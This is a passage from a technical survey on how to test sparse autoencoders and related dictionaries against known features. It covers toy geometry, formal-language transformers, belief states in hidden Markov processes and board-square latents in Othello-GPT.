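z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax turns the list of negative distances into activations that are zero or positive and add up to 1. Most are zero, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE had an F1 score of 1 for both the inner and the outer cluster, and with suitable settings the number of active latents closely followed the number of dimensions of each cluster.

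SpaDE also did well on trained networks with known labels. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents identified each part of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores for ten image classes, including perfect scores for a few, such as French horns.

But all these tests used mutually exclusive categories. A word has one part of speech, and each planted point belongs to one cluster. SpaDE isn't suited to superposition, where an activation is a sum of several features. Bhalla and colleagues, who include two of SpaDE's designers, considered two shapes in perpendicular subspaces. They proved that if points like SpaDE's cover the sums of the two shapes, they can't also lie close to either shape alone, provided the other shape stays away from the origin.

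Suppose an input contains one point from each of two circles. An ordinary SAE can cover eight positions on each circle with 16 latents, and the activations for one circle don't depend on the other. An encoder that stores a point for every combination of positions needs 64 latents, and no group of them represents one circle by itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs.

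### Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

A newer approach still adds the dictionary's units together, but makes each unit a small subspace. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the dictionary's directions into blocks of size b. In two of its three versions, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest overall activation and sets the rest to zero. Within a block, activations can be positive or negative and there is no sparsity, so one block with b = 2 can represent a whole circle.

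They tested this on sums of planted shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose firing best predicted the shape's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution that block reconstructed.

| Dictionary | Variance rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Ideal reference (oracle) | 0.99 |
| Three block-based versions | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

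SMixAE and MFA are earlier methods that also use multidimensional units. MFA did badly because it treats each input as coming from a single subspace, a problem similar to SpaDE's. When Fel and colleagues changed MFA to add contributions from several subspaces, its score rose to 0.88.

The comparison with TopK is less informative. If the score allows the SAE only one latent per shape, it can't do well on a circle, because one direction can explain at most half of a circle's variance. A fairer test would group the SAE's latents first, as Bhalla and colleagues did. The planted data also matches the assumptions behind block-based dictionaries exactly, so the test shows that these dictionaries work when those assumptions hold.

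Fel and colleagues also tried their method on InceptionV1, an image classifier whose neurons include well-known detectors for curves. Each of these neurons responds to a limited range of orientations, as does each SAE latent, but one block with b = 16 responded to all orientations. As a test curve turned through 360 degrees, the part of the block's activation that went round once accounted for 59% of the variance, and the parts that went round two and three times accounted for another 30%. These three parts take up six dimensions rather than tracing a flat circle, so a tester who assumed orientation needed only a plane would miss much of the structure.

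### Scores for groups of latents

Once the latents are in groups, a tester can match each group to a planted shape and score several things:

- **Subspace angles.** Let U be a set of perpendicular unit axes for the space that the group's decoder vectors span. The singular values of VᵀU are the cosines of the angles between this space and the planted one. If they all equal 1, the group's space contains the whole planted subspace.
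- **Position.** A linear map from the group's activations to cos θ and sin θ, fitted with labels, shows how well the group encodes the angle. Engels and colleagues fitted a map of this kind to a model's activations. The tester can report the average error in degrees on new data, where random guessing gives 90.
- **Reconstruction.** The tester rebuilds the input using only the group's latents and compares the result with the planted shape's contribution.
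- **Presence.** If the group counts as active whenever any of its latents fires, the tester can calculate precision, recall and F1 as for a single latent.
- **Grouping accuracy.** The tester assigns each latent to the planted subspace that contains most of its decoder vector, then compares these assignments with the groups. For one shape, a simple score is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either.

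A tester needs more than one of these measures. Eight narrow latents with one active at a time have perfect subspace angles, but they reconstruct 95% of the variance and recover the angle around the circle with an average error of 11 degrees. Two latents along the positive halves of the axes also have perfect subspace angles, but they reconstruct only half the variance.

Large groups of latents can get good subspace angles by chance. A random r-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space contains on average r/D of any direction's squared length. In Bhalla and colleagues' 128 dimensions, 32 random latents would contain on average a quarter of the squared length. Latents for other shapes can also carry information about the angle on the circle if their subspaces overlap with the circle's. The tester should therefore repeat the scoring with random groups of the same size. The tester should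 also fit the linear map to the full activations to see how accurately any linear method can read the angle on the circle.

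## Testing on formal languages and hidden Markov processes

A sparse dictionary is harder to score on a transformer trained on sequences with known rules than on a toy superposition model. The experimenter knows what an ideal predictor would track, but can't read directly from the weights whether or where the network stores that information. If no latent matches it, the dictionary may have missed it or the network may not have stored it.

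### Three small grammars

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on three artificial languages and looked for latents that matched their rules. Each language comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols by applying randomly chosen rules from a fixed set.

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested sequences of two types of bracket. A predictor has to remember which brackets are open and in what order.
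- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions that put the operator first. An operator takes one, two or three arguments, and the numbers are single digits.
- English is a small fragment of the language with subject-verb-object sentences. It has six parts of speech, with ten words each.

In Expr, a predictor needs only to count how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator with n arguments adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. For a two-argument operator followed by 3 and 7, the count goes from 1 to 2, then 1, then 0, and the expression is complete.

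The transformers had two blocks and 128-dimensional activations. Over 99% of the strings they generated were valid, so they had learned the rules in some form. The team trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first block.

### What the latents matched

Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand, proposed an explanation for each promising one, and measured how well the explanation correlated with the latent's activation.

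| Language | Latent active on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Points where exactly one more expression is needed | 0.97 |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.99 |
| English | Verbs | 0.96 |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.93 |
| Dyck-2 | Brackets at a depth of 11 or more | 0.92 |

The Expr latent picks out one value of the counter, and the Dyck-2 latent responds to depths above a threshold. None of these latents is a counter, so a tester who looked only for a latent that grew steadily with depth would have missed both.

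The team started from latents, as Bricken and colleagues did with their Arabic latent, so we can't tell from the correlations how many variables the dictionaries missed. The English and Dyck-2 latents in the table also come from SAEs with k = 128, equal to the number of dimensions, so k hardly constrains the dictionary, as in the small toy models. The Expr latent came from a stricter SAE with k = 16. One value of k may not suit a whole grammar, since Hindupur and colleagues found that the parts of speech in this English fragment took up different numbers of dimensions and needed different values of k.

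The results depended heavily on the training settings. Menon and colleagues measured this by replacing the first block's output with the SAE's reconstruction and counting how often the transformer still generated valid strings.

| SAE | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, no normalisation | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| TopK, inputs normalised | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
| TopK, inputs and decoder normalised, extra bias | 3% | 69% | 50% |
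| TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| L1, no normalisation | 0.01% | 33% | 0.3% |

Each figure is an average over all widths and sparsity settings, so 49% could come from a mixture of excellent and useless SAEs. The L1 figures for Dyck-2 and English are so low that no L1 SAE can have worked well on either, although other penalties might have done better.

### Clamping a latent

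To test whether the transformers used these latents, the team ran each model on the SAE's reconstruction with one latent clamped (held at a fixed value).

In Expr, they clamped the latent for "one more expression needed" to zero, its positive maximum or its negative maximum while the model completed four sequences that needed 1, 2, 4 and 8 more expressions. If the model relied on this latent to decide when to stop, forcing it on should have made the model stop after one more expression. Instead, the model generated the correct number of expressions every time.

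In English, clamping the adjective latent on every word while the model generated sentences hardly changed the mixture of words or the share of grammatical sentences. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so an effective latent should have changed the mixture.

Menon and colleagues conclude that the latents correlate with the variables but don't affect the model's computation. But other latents may carry the same information. The toy English language has only ten adjectives, and an SAE with k = 128 has room for latents that identify each of them. The second block could then compute the part of speech from those latents even with the adjective latent clamped. Simultaneously clamping all the latents that help to predict the variable would distinguish these explanations better.

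### Training latents to have an effect

The team's remedy was to add a causal loss to the SAE's training. Let l₁ and l₂ be the latent activations for two words in the same sequence, and let g(l) be the transformer's scores for the next word when it continues from latent activations l. The new term is the mean squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the latent activations are halfway between those of two words, for example, the output scores should be halfway too. For each word, the team chose the partner with the most similar latent activations, so that the SAE would learn from small changes.

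With this loss, the SAEs learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping these latents had the predicted effects. Clamping the adjective latent, for instance, made nouns more common. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mixture of words changed much.

Menon and colleagues take this fall as evidence that correlated features are hard to separate. But clamping even a perfect adjective latent on at every word would cause it, because the model should then produce one noun after another, which the grammar forbids. Clamping the latent at a single position would be a fairer test.

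The loss also favours latents whose effect on the output is close to linear, and the team argues that the transformer's MLP layers are closer to linear than its attention layers. After an adjective, verb or adverb, the word itself determines what can come next. After a noun, the model needs attention to determine whether the noun was a subject or an object. With this loss, the SAEs found no latents for nouns, and the method found nothing in Dyck-2 or Expr, where the model has to track earlier symbols. So the network may still use a variable that is missing from such a dictionary.

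### Beliefs about a hidden state

In a hidden Markov process, the predictor sees the symbols but never the state that produces them. The best it can do is track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. (In Othello, the moves determine the position exactly, so the belief state is simply the board.)

A standard example is Mess3, which has three hidden states, each matched to one of three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

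Suppose all three states are equally likely at first, and the first symbol is A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, the update is:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Chance of emitting B | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
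| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The predictor now thinks state 2 is most likely, but state 1 is still plausible because the process rarely moves.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern inside the triangle.

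### Finding the triangle in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3. They then used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The regression recovered the fractal from the final layer's 64 dimensions.

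The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the team fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone didn't create the fractal.

For Mess3, the probabilities above imply that the next symbol is a given state's letter with probability 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in that state. Because this relation is linear, a linear probe can't distinguish a network that represents the beliefs from one that represents only the next-symbol probabilities, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*.

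Shai and colleagues also tested a process that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 possible belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations correlated much more strongly with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

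But the researchers found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers, so an SAE trained on any single layer couldn't have recovered it. The position within a layer matters too. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found the correct geometry in a one-layer transformer only after the MLP. Between the attention step and the MLP, they found a different fractal. At that point, the network has added up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, whereas in a full Bayesian update the effect of each symbol depends on the others.

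### What an SAE makes of a triangle

An SAE could represent the triangle with three latents, one for each corner, but their activations would not normally equal the beliefs. Suppose the SAE's bias is at the centre of the triangle, so the directions to the corners are 120 degrees apart and sum to zero. Subtracting the same amount from all three activations then leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a sparsity penalty favours subtracting the smallest belief from each. The belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) becomes the activations (0.303, 0.541, 0), and complete uncertainty activates none of the latents. A linear map from the three latents can still recover the beliefs exactly.

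If k is small or the dictionary is wide, the SAE may instead use many latents that each cover part of the triangle, just as narrow latents can together cover a planted circle.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) tested whether a triangle can be recovered from the latents. The test data came from five independent processes, three of them versions of Mess3, whose outputs were encoded together as one of 432 tokens. A small transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

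Levinson trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents on this transformer and analysed them in three steps:

1. Group latents whose decoder vectors lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace.
2. Reconstruct the activations from one group at a time.
3. Fit a simplex to the result, so that each activation becomes a weighted mixture of the corners.

Each of the five processes matched a different group. The groups predicted beliefs for the three Mess3 processes with R² values of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31, and the states of the other two processes with 0.55 and 0.58, for an average of 0.61. For the Mess3 groups, the fit also consistently indicated three corners. But these scores come from the best of many settings, and choosing the best setting requires knowing the true beliefs.

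The latents in the best group covered different regions. For example, one was active near one corner of each Mess3 triangle, and another was active near the other two corners.

When the truth is unknown, a triangle is hard to interpret, because three latents for mutually exclusive things, such as text in the first, second and third person, can also form one even if the network isn't tracking probabilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact and checks for it by testing whether the mixture weights predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent does.

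Levinson applied the test to 13 groups of latents from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Five passed, either near the corners or in the interior of the simplex. The results table shows no passes among three groups of randomly chosen latents, although its caption mentions one.

Passing the test is weak evidence of beliefs, because the test compares predictions from several mixture weights with predictions from a single latent. Two latents for unrelated features could also predict the next token better together than either does alone. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the group with the strongest result. A stricter test would compare predictions from the mixture weights with those from a regression on all the latents in the group.

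### Recovering state transitions

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether an SAE makes it easier to recover the hidden states and the transitions between them. It trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The symbols usually revealed the state in the easy version but revealed very little about it in the hard version.

The method sorts activations into four clusters, matches the clusters to the hidden states, and counts how often the sequence moves from one cluster to another. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true transition probabilities and the estimated ones, where zero is a perfect match.

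| Input to the clustering | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer's activations | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| SAE | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained transformer's activations | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The SAE didn't improve the result in any version, but it had only 128 latents and trained for two passes over about 19,000 activations, so it may have been undertrained. Its settings were also fixed in advance.

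Four clusters are also a crude summary of a continuous belief. Even in the easy version, an ideal predictor could guess the hidden state correctly only 56% of the time. The transition probabilities between its best guesses would differ from those between the true states, so even perfect beliefs might not give a score of zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an SAE could represent the beliefs themselves.

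The untrained transformers are more informative. They scored almost as well as the trained ones in the easy version, and training clearly helped only in the medium version. An untrained transformer still passes on information about recent symbols, which is nearly enough to identify the state when symbols reveal it.

### Checking the network before the dictionary

Before faulting an SAE for missing a variable, a tester should train a linear probe for that variable on the SAE's input activations. If the probe fails, the network may not represent the variable linearly in those activations, and an SAE can't be expected to find it.

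In Abdullah X's study, probes recovered the belief states from untrained transformers about as well as from trained ones, and probes given only the last four symbols did as well or better. Testers should therefore check a successful probe against both controls.

The probe may also find a direction that the network doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) re-examined the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. An ordinary regression probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the probe's directions barely changed the predictions.

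The reason is how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. An SAE has no reason to learn such a direction, because ignoring it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

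Ridge regression, which includes the penalty, mostly solved this. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ whose probe best steered the model's predictions. Its squared error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger, but its error when steering was about 100 times smaller.

Steering can work very well when it changes a whole belief. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on pairs of interacting processes and replaced the belief about one process with a belief from another sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The method didn't work for every process they tried. A tester who clamps a single latent and sees no effect should try steering the probe's whole subspace before concluding that the network doesn't use the variable.

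Once a ridge probe has passed these checks, the tester can train a new one on the SAE's reconstructions and compare the results:

| Probe on activations | Probe on reconstructions | Matching latent or group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | None | The network doesn't represent the variable linearly here |
| Works | Fails | None | The dictionary has lost it |
| Works | Works | None | The dictionary has spread it over many latents |
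| Works | Works | Found | The dictionary has recovered it |

For example, the R² of 0.31 for one of Levinson's Mess3 processes could reflect a weak representation in the transformer, information lost by the SAE, or latents clustered into the wrong groups. Running the two probes would narrow down the cause.

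## Looking for board squares in Othello-GPT

An Othello board has 64 squares, and each is empty or holds one of the two players' discs, which gives 192 board state properties to use as candidate features. Several teams have checked how many of these properties have their own latent.

### The board inside the network

Othello players take turns placing a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and discs never leave the board.

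Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations, and it predicts the next square played from only the list of squares played so far. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was only 0.02% when the team left out every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

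The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, but linear probes never got below 20%. It seemed that SAEs might fail to find the board squares, because they represent features as directions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had been given the wrong labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To get the colour, a probe would have to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023)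 reports that they work even on a single-layer version of the network. A dictionary that captured these features perfectly would therefore fail a test that looked for "black disc on d3".

The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations to change the owner of one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the added direction.

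Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board that the probes had missed. A three-way probe for one square depends on two directions. After the team removed both from the layer-5 activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. That is the same as guessing at random among the three states, which is oddly low, since always answering "empty" would be right about half the time. Still, the size of the drop suggests that there is no second copy that a linear probe can easily read. If so, an SAE can't have found the squares in directions that the probes missed.

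### Nine out of 180

In early 2024 an interpretability researcher tested whether an SAE would find these properties without labels. The researcher trained an Othello-GPT of the original size, but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. About 5% of the model's predicted moves were illegal, and linear probes at layer 6 misclassified about 10% of squares.

The researcher scored latents by AUROC, the probability that a latent is more active on a random position with the property than on a random position without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researcher set the threshold at 0.9, which the probes passed for 180 of the 192 properties. The other 12 belong to the four central squares, which are never empty.

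The SAE was an early L1 design with 1,024 latents and tied weights, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors were the same. It trained for four passes over layer-6 activations from 100,000 games. An average input activated about 122 latents, and the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance.

Only nine properties had a latent that passed, and all nine were about whether a square was empty. The best latent for the owner of a disc scored 0.86, on a corner square. The best score away from the corners was 0.83.

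Whether a square is empty and who owns a corner disc are easy to compute. A square stops being empty when its name appears in the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues could read emptiness with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. Corner discs can never change colour, so their owner depends only on who played there. For any other disc, the network has to account for every flip.

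The researcher repeated the SAE training with ten random seeds. The successes were consistently on the same squares, mainly the corners and the ring around the centre. Corners were the only squares where any latent qualified as a "mine" or "yours" feature.

After readers suggested untying the weights and trying earlier layers, the researcher raised the total to 33 of 180. Another team then reported that it had already trained SAEs of various widths and penalties on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT and had gotten results very similar to those of the first test.

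### Two more favourable reports

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues reported that their dictionaries found all types of features known from probing. They used a smaller transformer, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and trained a separate dictionary on the output of each attention and MLP layer. Early layers had latents for the latest move, such as one for a disc placed on a4 that flips the disc above it, and middle layers had latents for the state of particular squares.

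This is consistent with the count of 9 or 33. The paper's claim is about types, not how many of the 192 properties have a latent, and one good latent for one square is enough to show that a type exists. The dictionaries' task was also easier in one respect, because each received only what a single layer had just added, while an SAE on the residual stream has to separate everything added to it so far.

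In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at every layer of an 8-layer Othello-GPT, with ten seeds. From each run, they took the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 and mapped which squares they tracked. The squares were mostly corners and edges in layer 1 and included more of the centre in layers 2 and 4.

An AUROC threshold of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Suppose a square is equally likely to be filled at any point in the game, and a latent tracks only the number of moves played. Over the middle 52 moves, that latent would have an AUROC of about 0.79 for whether the square is filled, even though it contains no information specific to that square. It would pass a threshold of 0.7 but fail one of 0.9. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing positions with the same number of moves.

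Du and colleagues also looked for latents that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that it can never flip again. In layer 2, the best scores, 0.95, were for two corners. But a corner disc is always stable, so a "stable" corner is just a filled one. The same two latents' scores fell for squares further along the edge, as expected if they tracked the corner. The team acknowledged that its stability latents might be made up of simpler corner and edge properties. A second seed produced different latents.

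### Was something undertrained?

A poor representation of the board can't be the main explanation for these results, even though the weaker transformer gets 5% of moves wrong. The second team got similar results on the original network, which almost never makes an illegal move. The weaker network's probes had also passed for 180 properties, so the information was there.

The possibility that the SAE was undertrained is harder to dismiss. It saw only about 5 million different activations, four times each, and one reader noted that longer training was still improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared much larger SAEs, each with 8,192 latents, on layer 5 of the original network. The ones the team trained itself saw 300 million activations.

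These dictionaries did better. The team measured coverage, which takes the F1 of the best single latent for each property and averages it over the board. Coverage reached about 0.5. The scoring left out the 64 "empty" properties but still divided by 192, so the highest possible coverage was 0.667, and a coverage of 0.5 means the average F1 for "mine" and "yours" was about 0.75. A latent that was always active would get about 0.4.

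So better dictionaries contain latents that partly track who owns a disc. The comparison can't show whether width, training time or SAE type made the difference, since all three changed. It also uses a different score from the 2024 test. An average of 0.75 still leaves many squares without a clean latent, even though linear probes read the board from the same layer with 99.4% accuracy.

Anyone repeating the test should also check the data first. Cao and colleagues found that the activation vector at the first move has a length of about 300, compared with 23 at other positions, so it can dominate an SAE's reconstruction error. They excluded it when measuring how activations change during a game. They also found that a widely used file of games leaves out many games with one of the four openings, so that opening makes up 11% of the games instead of 25%. This imbalance alone can skew the scores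 for individual squares.

### The choice of layer

Moving to earlier layers helped more than untying the weights. In the researcher's own network, layers 2 and 3 worked best, and one SAE on layer 3 had about 30 latents that passed. Nearly all of these were for squares in the ring around the centre or on the edge of the board, and only one was for a square in the ring between them.

Linear probes, by contrast, get more accurate with depth. In the original network they read 98.3% of squares correctly after the fourth layer and 99.5% near the end. A probe only needs the information to be present, whereas an SAE's latents capture whatever accounts for most of the variation. By the later layers, much of that variation may concern which moves are legal.

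Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of the game, from about move 30, the network sometimes had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the first layer where the probes read the whole board correctly. This became more common as the board filled up. The network may then use shortcuts that don't need every square, although changing a disc's owner still changed the predicted moves in these positions.

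Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a disc useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves. They trained a 6-layer Othello transformer and scored linear probes separately on useful and useless discs. The probes did better on useful discs at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

The paper traces the gap to how the network learns. The part of the training signal that comes from predicting the next move strengthened the representation of useful discs but had no clear effect on useless ones. The network still learns about useless discs in two other ways. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter in a few moves, and later positions can draw on what the network computed earlier. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learned where a disc mattered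 also runs where the disc doesn't matter. The results come from a single training run, and the team measured these influences only for the 16 central squares.

In an SAE test, "d3 is mine" may therefore be represented strongly in some positions and weakly in others. A latent could fire only when d3 affects the legal moves, and the score would then count the other positions where d3 is mine as misses. Measuring recall separately for positions where the disc affects the legal moves and positions where it doesn't would show how often that happens. Nobody has yet reported recall split this way for an SAE.

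### Latents for several squares at once

An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent to represent several squares. One latent in the 2024 test was most active when the five squares from f2 to f6 all held white discs, and weakly active when e2 to e6 did. Lines of one colour are common in Othello because a move flips whole lines.

As with the red triangle, using one latent for several properties lowers the total activation, but here the reduction is larger. Suppose the directions for five "mine" properties are perpendicular and each has strength 1. Five separate latents have activations that sum to 5. One latent along the sum of the five directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √5, or about 2.24. The SAE had 1,024 latents for 192 properties, so it had many left over for common lines.

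A latent like this does badly on a test of single squares even if it is never wrong. If it fires only when the property is true, and on a share r of those cases, its AUROC is

r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

The second term accounts for ties, which count as half. To reach 0.9, the latent has to fire on 80% of the cases. A latent for a line of five discs might fire on 30% of the positions where f4 is "mine", for a score of 0.65.

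If merging is the explanation, several latents together should identify squares that no single latent does. The results of Cao and colleagues fit this prediction. They labelled each latent with every property that it predicted with at least 95% precision, then rebuilt the board from the labels of all the active latents. The best dictionary reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with about 0.75 for the best single latents. Much of the information about the board therefore seems to be spread over latents that are reliable but too specific to identify a square alone. Merging can't be the full explanation, though, because the worst of the eight types reached only 0.46 at a similar L0.

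### A board is not sparse

SAEs are designed for data in which only a small share of the features is active on any input, and Othello boards don't meet this condition. With three features per square, every position has exactly 64 of the 192 features active, or one in three. An SAE can reduce this share by using its bias to represent an empty board, so that only discs need latents. After 30 moves the board has 34 discs, so 34 of the remaining 128 features are still active. SynthSAEBench also has an average of 34 active features per input, but out of 16,384.

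The problem does not ease later in the game. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), 99.1% of the synthetic games last the full 60 moves, by which time every square holds a disc.

The board doesn't need superposition either. A square's three exclusive states take up two dimensions, and the four central squares, which are never empty, need only one each. That makes 60 × 2 + 4 = 124 dimensions, and the network has 512. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) checks this count by compressing the 192 probe directions. The probes still read 99% of squares correctly in 120 dimensions, but only 85% in 80. So the SAE's difficulty with the board doesn't come from a shortage of dimensions, which is the problem SAEs were designed to solve.

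The 2024 SAE used about 122 active latents per input, a high number that the researcher accepted because the board alone needs 64. The density of the board features therefore doesn't mean that the SAE ran out of active latents, though nobody knows how many other features are active alongside the board. The L1 penalty applies to every active latent, so the more features are active together, the more the SAE can reduce the penalty by merging them.

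Density may also explain which squares the SAE found. The squares around the centre fill up early, so "empty" is rare there. Corners probably stay empty for longer, so "mine" and "yours" are rare there. In both places the SAE found the rare state, which suits a sparse latent best. But these properties are also the easiest to compute, so ease of computation could explain the pattern too. Comparing each property's AUROC with how often it is true, separately for squares that can and can't flip, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

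### Are squares the right features?

Several readers of the 2024 test objected that the tester can't assume the network's units are board squares. People describe a position square by square, but Othello-GPT learned only to predict legal moves and might use other units.

There is good evidence for units other than single squares. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, with the state of every square, the latest move and the latest flips as inputs. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule combines squares, such as an empty square next to one of "yours" with one of "mine" beyond it, which makes the empty square a legal move. Switching off the neurons for one such pattern lowered the move's probability about twice as much when that pattern made the move legal as when a different pattern did.

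*Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, a student project from 2023, found signs of something similar in SAEs on layer 4 of the original network. The students couldn't make sense of most latents, but some were active mainly when the next move fell in one small region of the board. In games of random moves, nothing can predict which legal move comes next, so these latents probably track where the legal moves are.

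Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 of up to 97%, but that property isn't among the 192 either.

A different challenge to the list comes from Lee and colleagues, who asked whether the 192 directions are really separate. They trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states. The score for square s being in state c is

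score = rₛᵀ B f_c

where B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. Every square shares the same three state vectors, and every state shares the same square vectors. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary linear probes with 42% fewer parameters. It could also be used to change the board, with almost no errors in the predicted moves.

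The square vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board, which is not part of the network's input. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. Distances between rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between squares. They explained 24% in a control with random directions but realistic positions, so some of the pattern comes from the games and the probe's design.

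If neighbouring squares are related in this way, a latent for a patch of the board might reflect the network's structure and not just the effect of the sparsity penalty. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that some SAE latents correspond to such interactions between parts. They don't claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and states separately, and the compression from 64 numbers per square to 52 is modest.

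The network does use the squares, since changing the direction for one square changes the legal moves it predicts as the rules require. The squares and the patterns are probably steps in the same calculation, with the earlier layers working out the squares and layers 5 and 6 combining them into legal moves. Both are present in the residual stream at layer 6. A dictionary that has latents only for the patterns has therefore missed features the network uses, but its pattern latents aren't mistakes.

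The researcher who ran the 2024 test accepted that the network might have other units, but replied that this was part of the point. An SAE can produce many latents that people understand and still leave out some of the network's features that people would also understand. Someone relying on the SAE to find a particular known property could therefore miss it, even if the other latents look sensible.

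## Scoring whole dictionaries on chess and Othello boards

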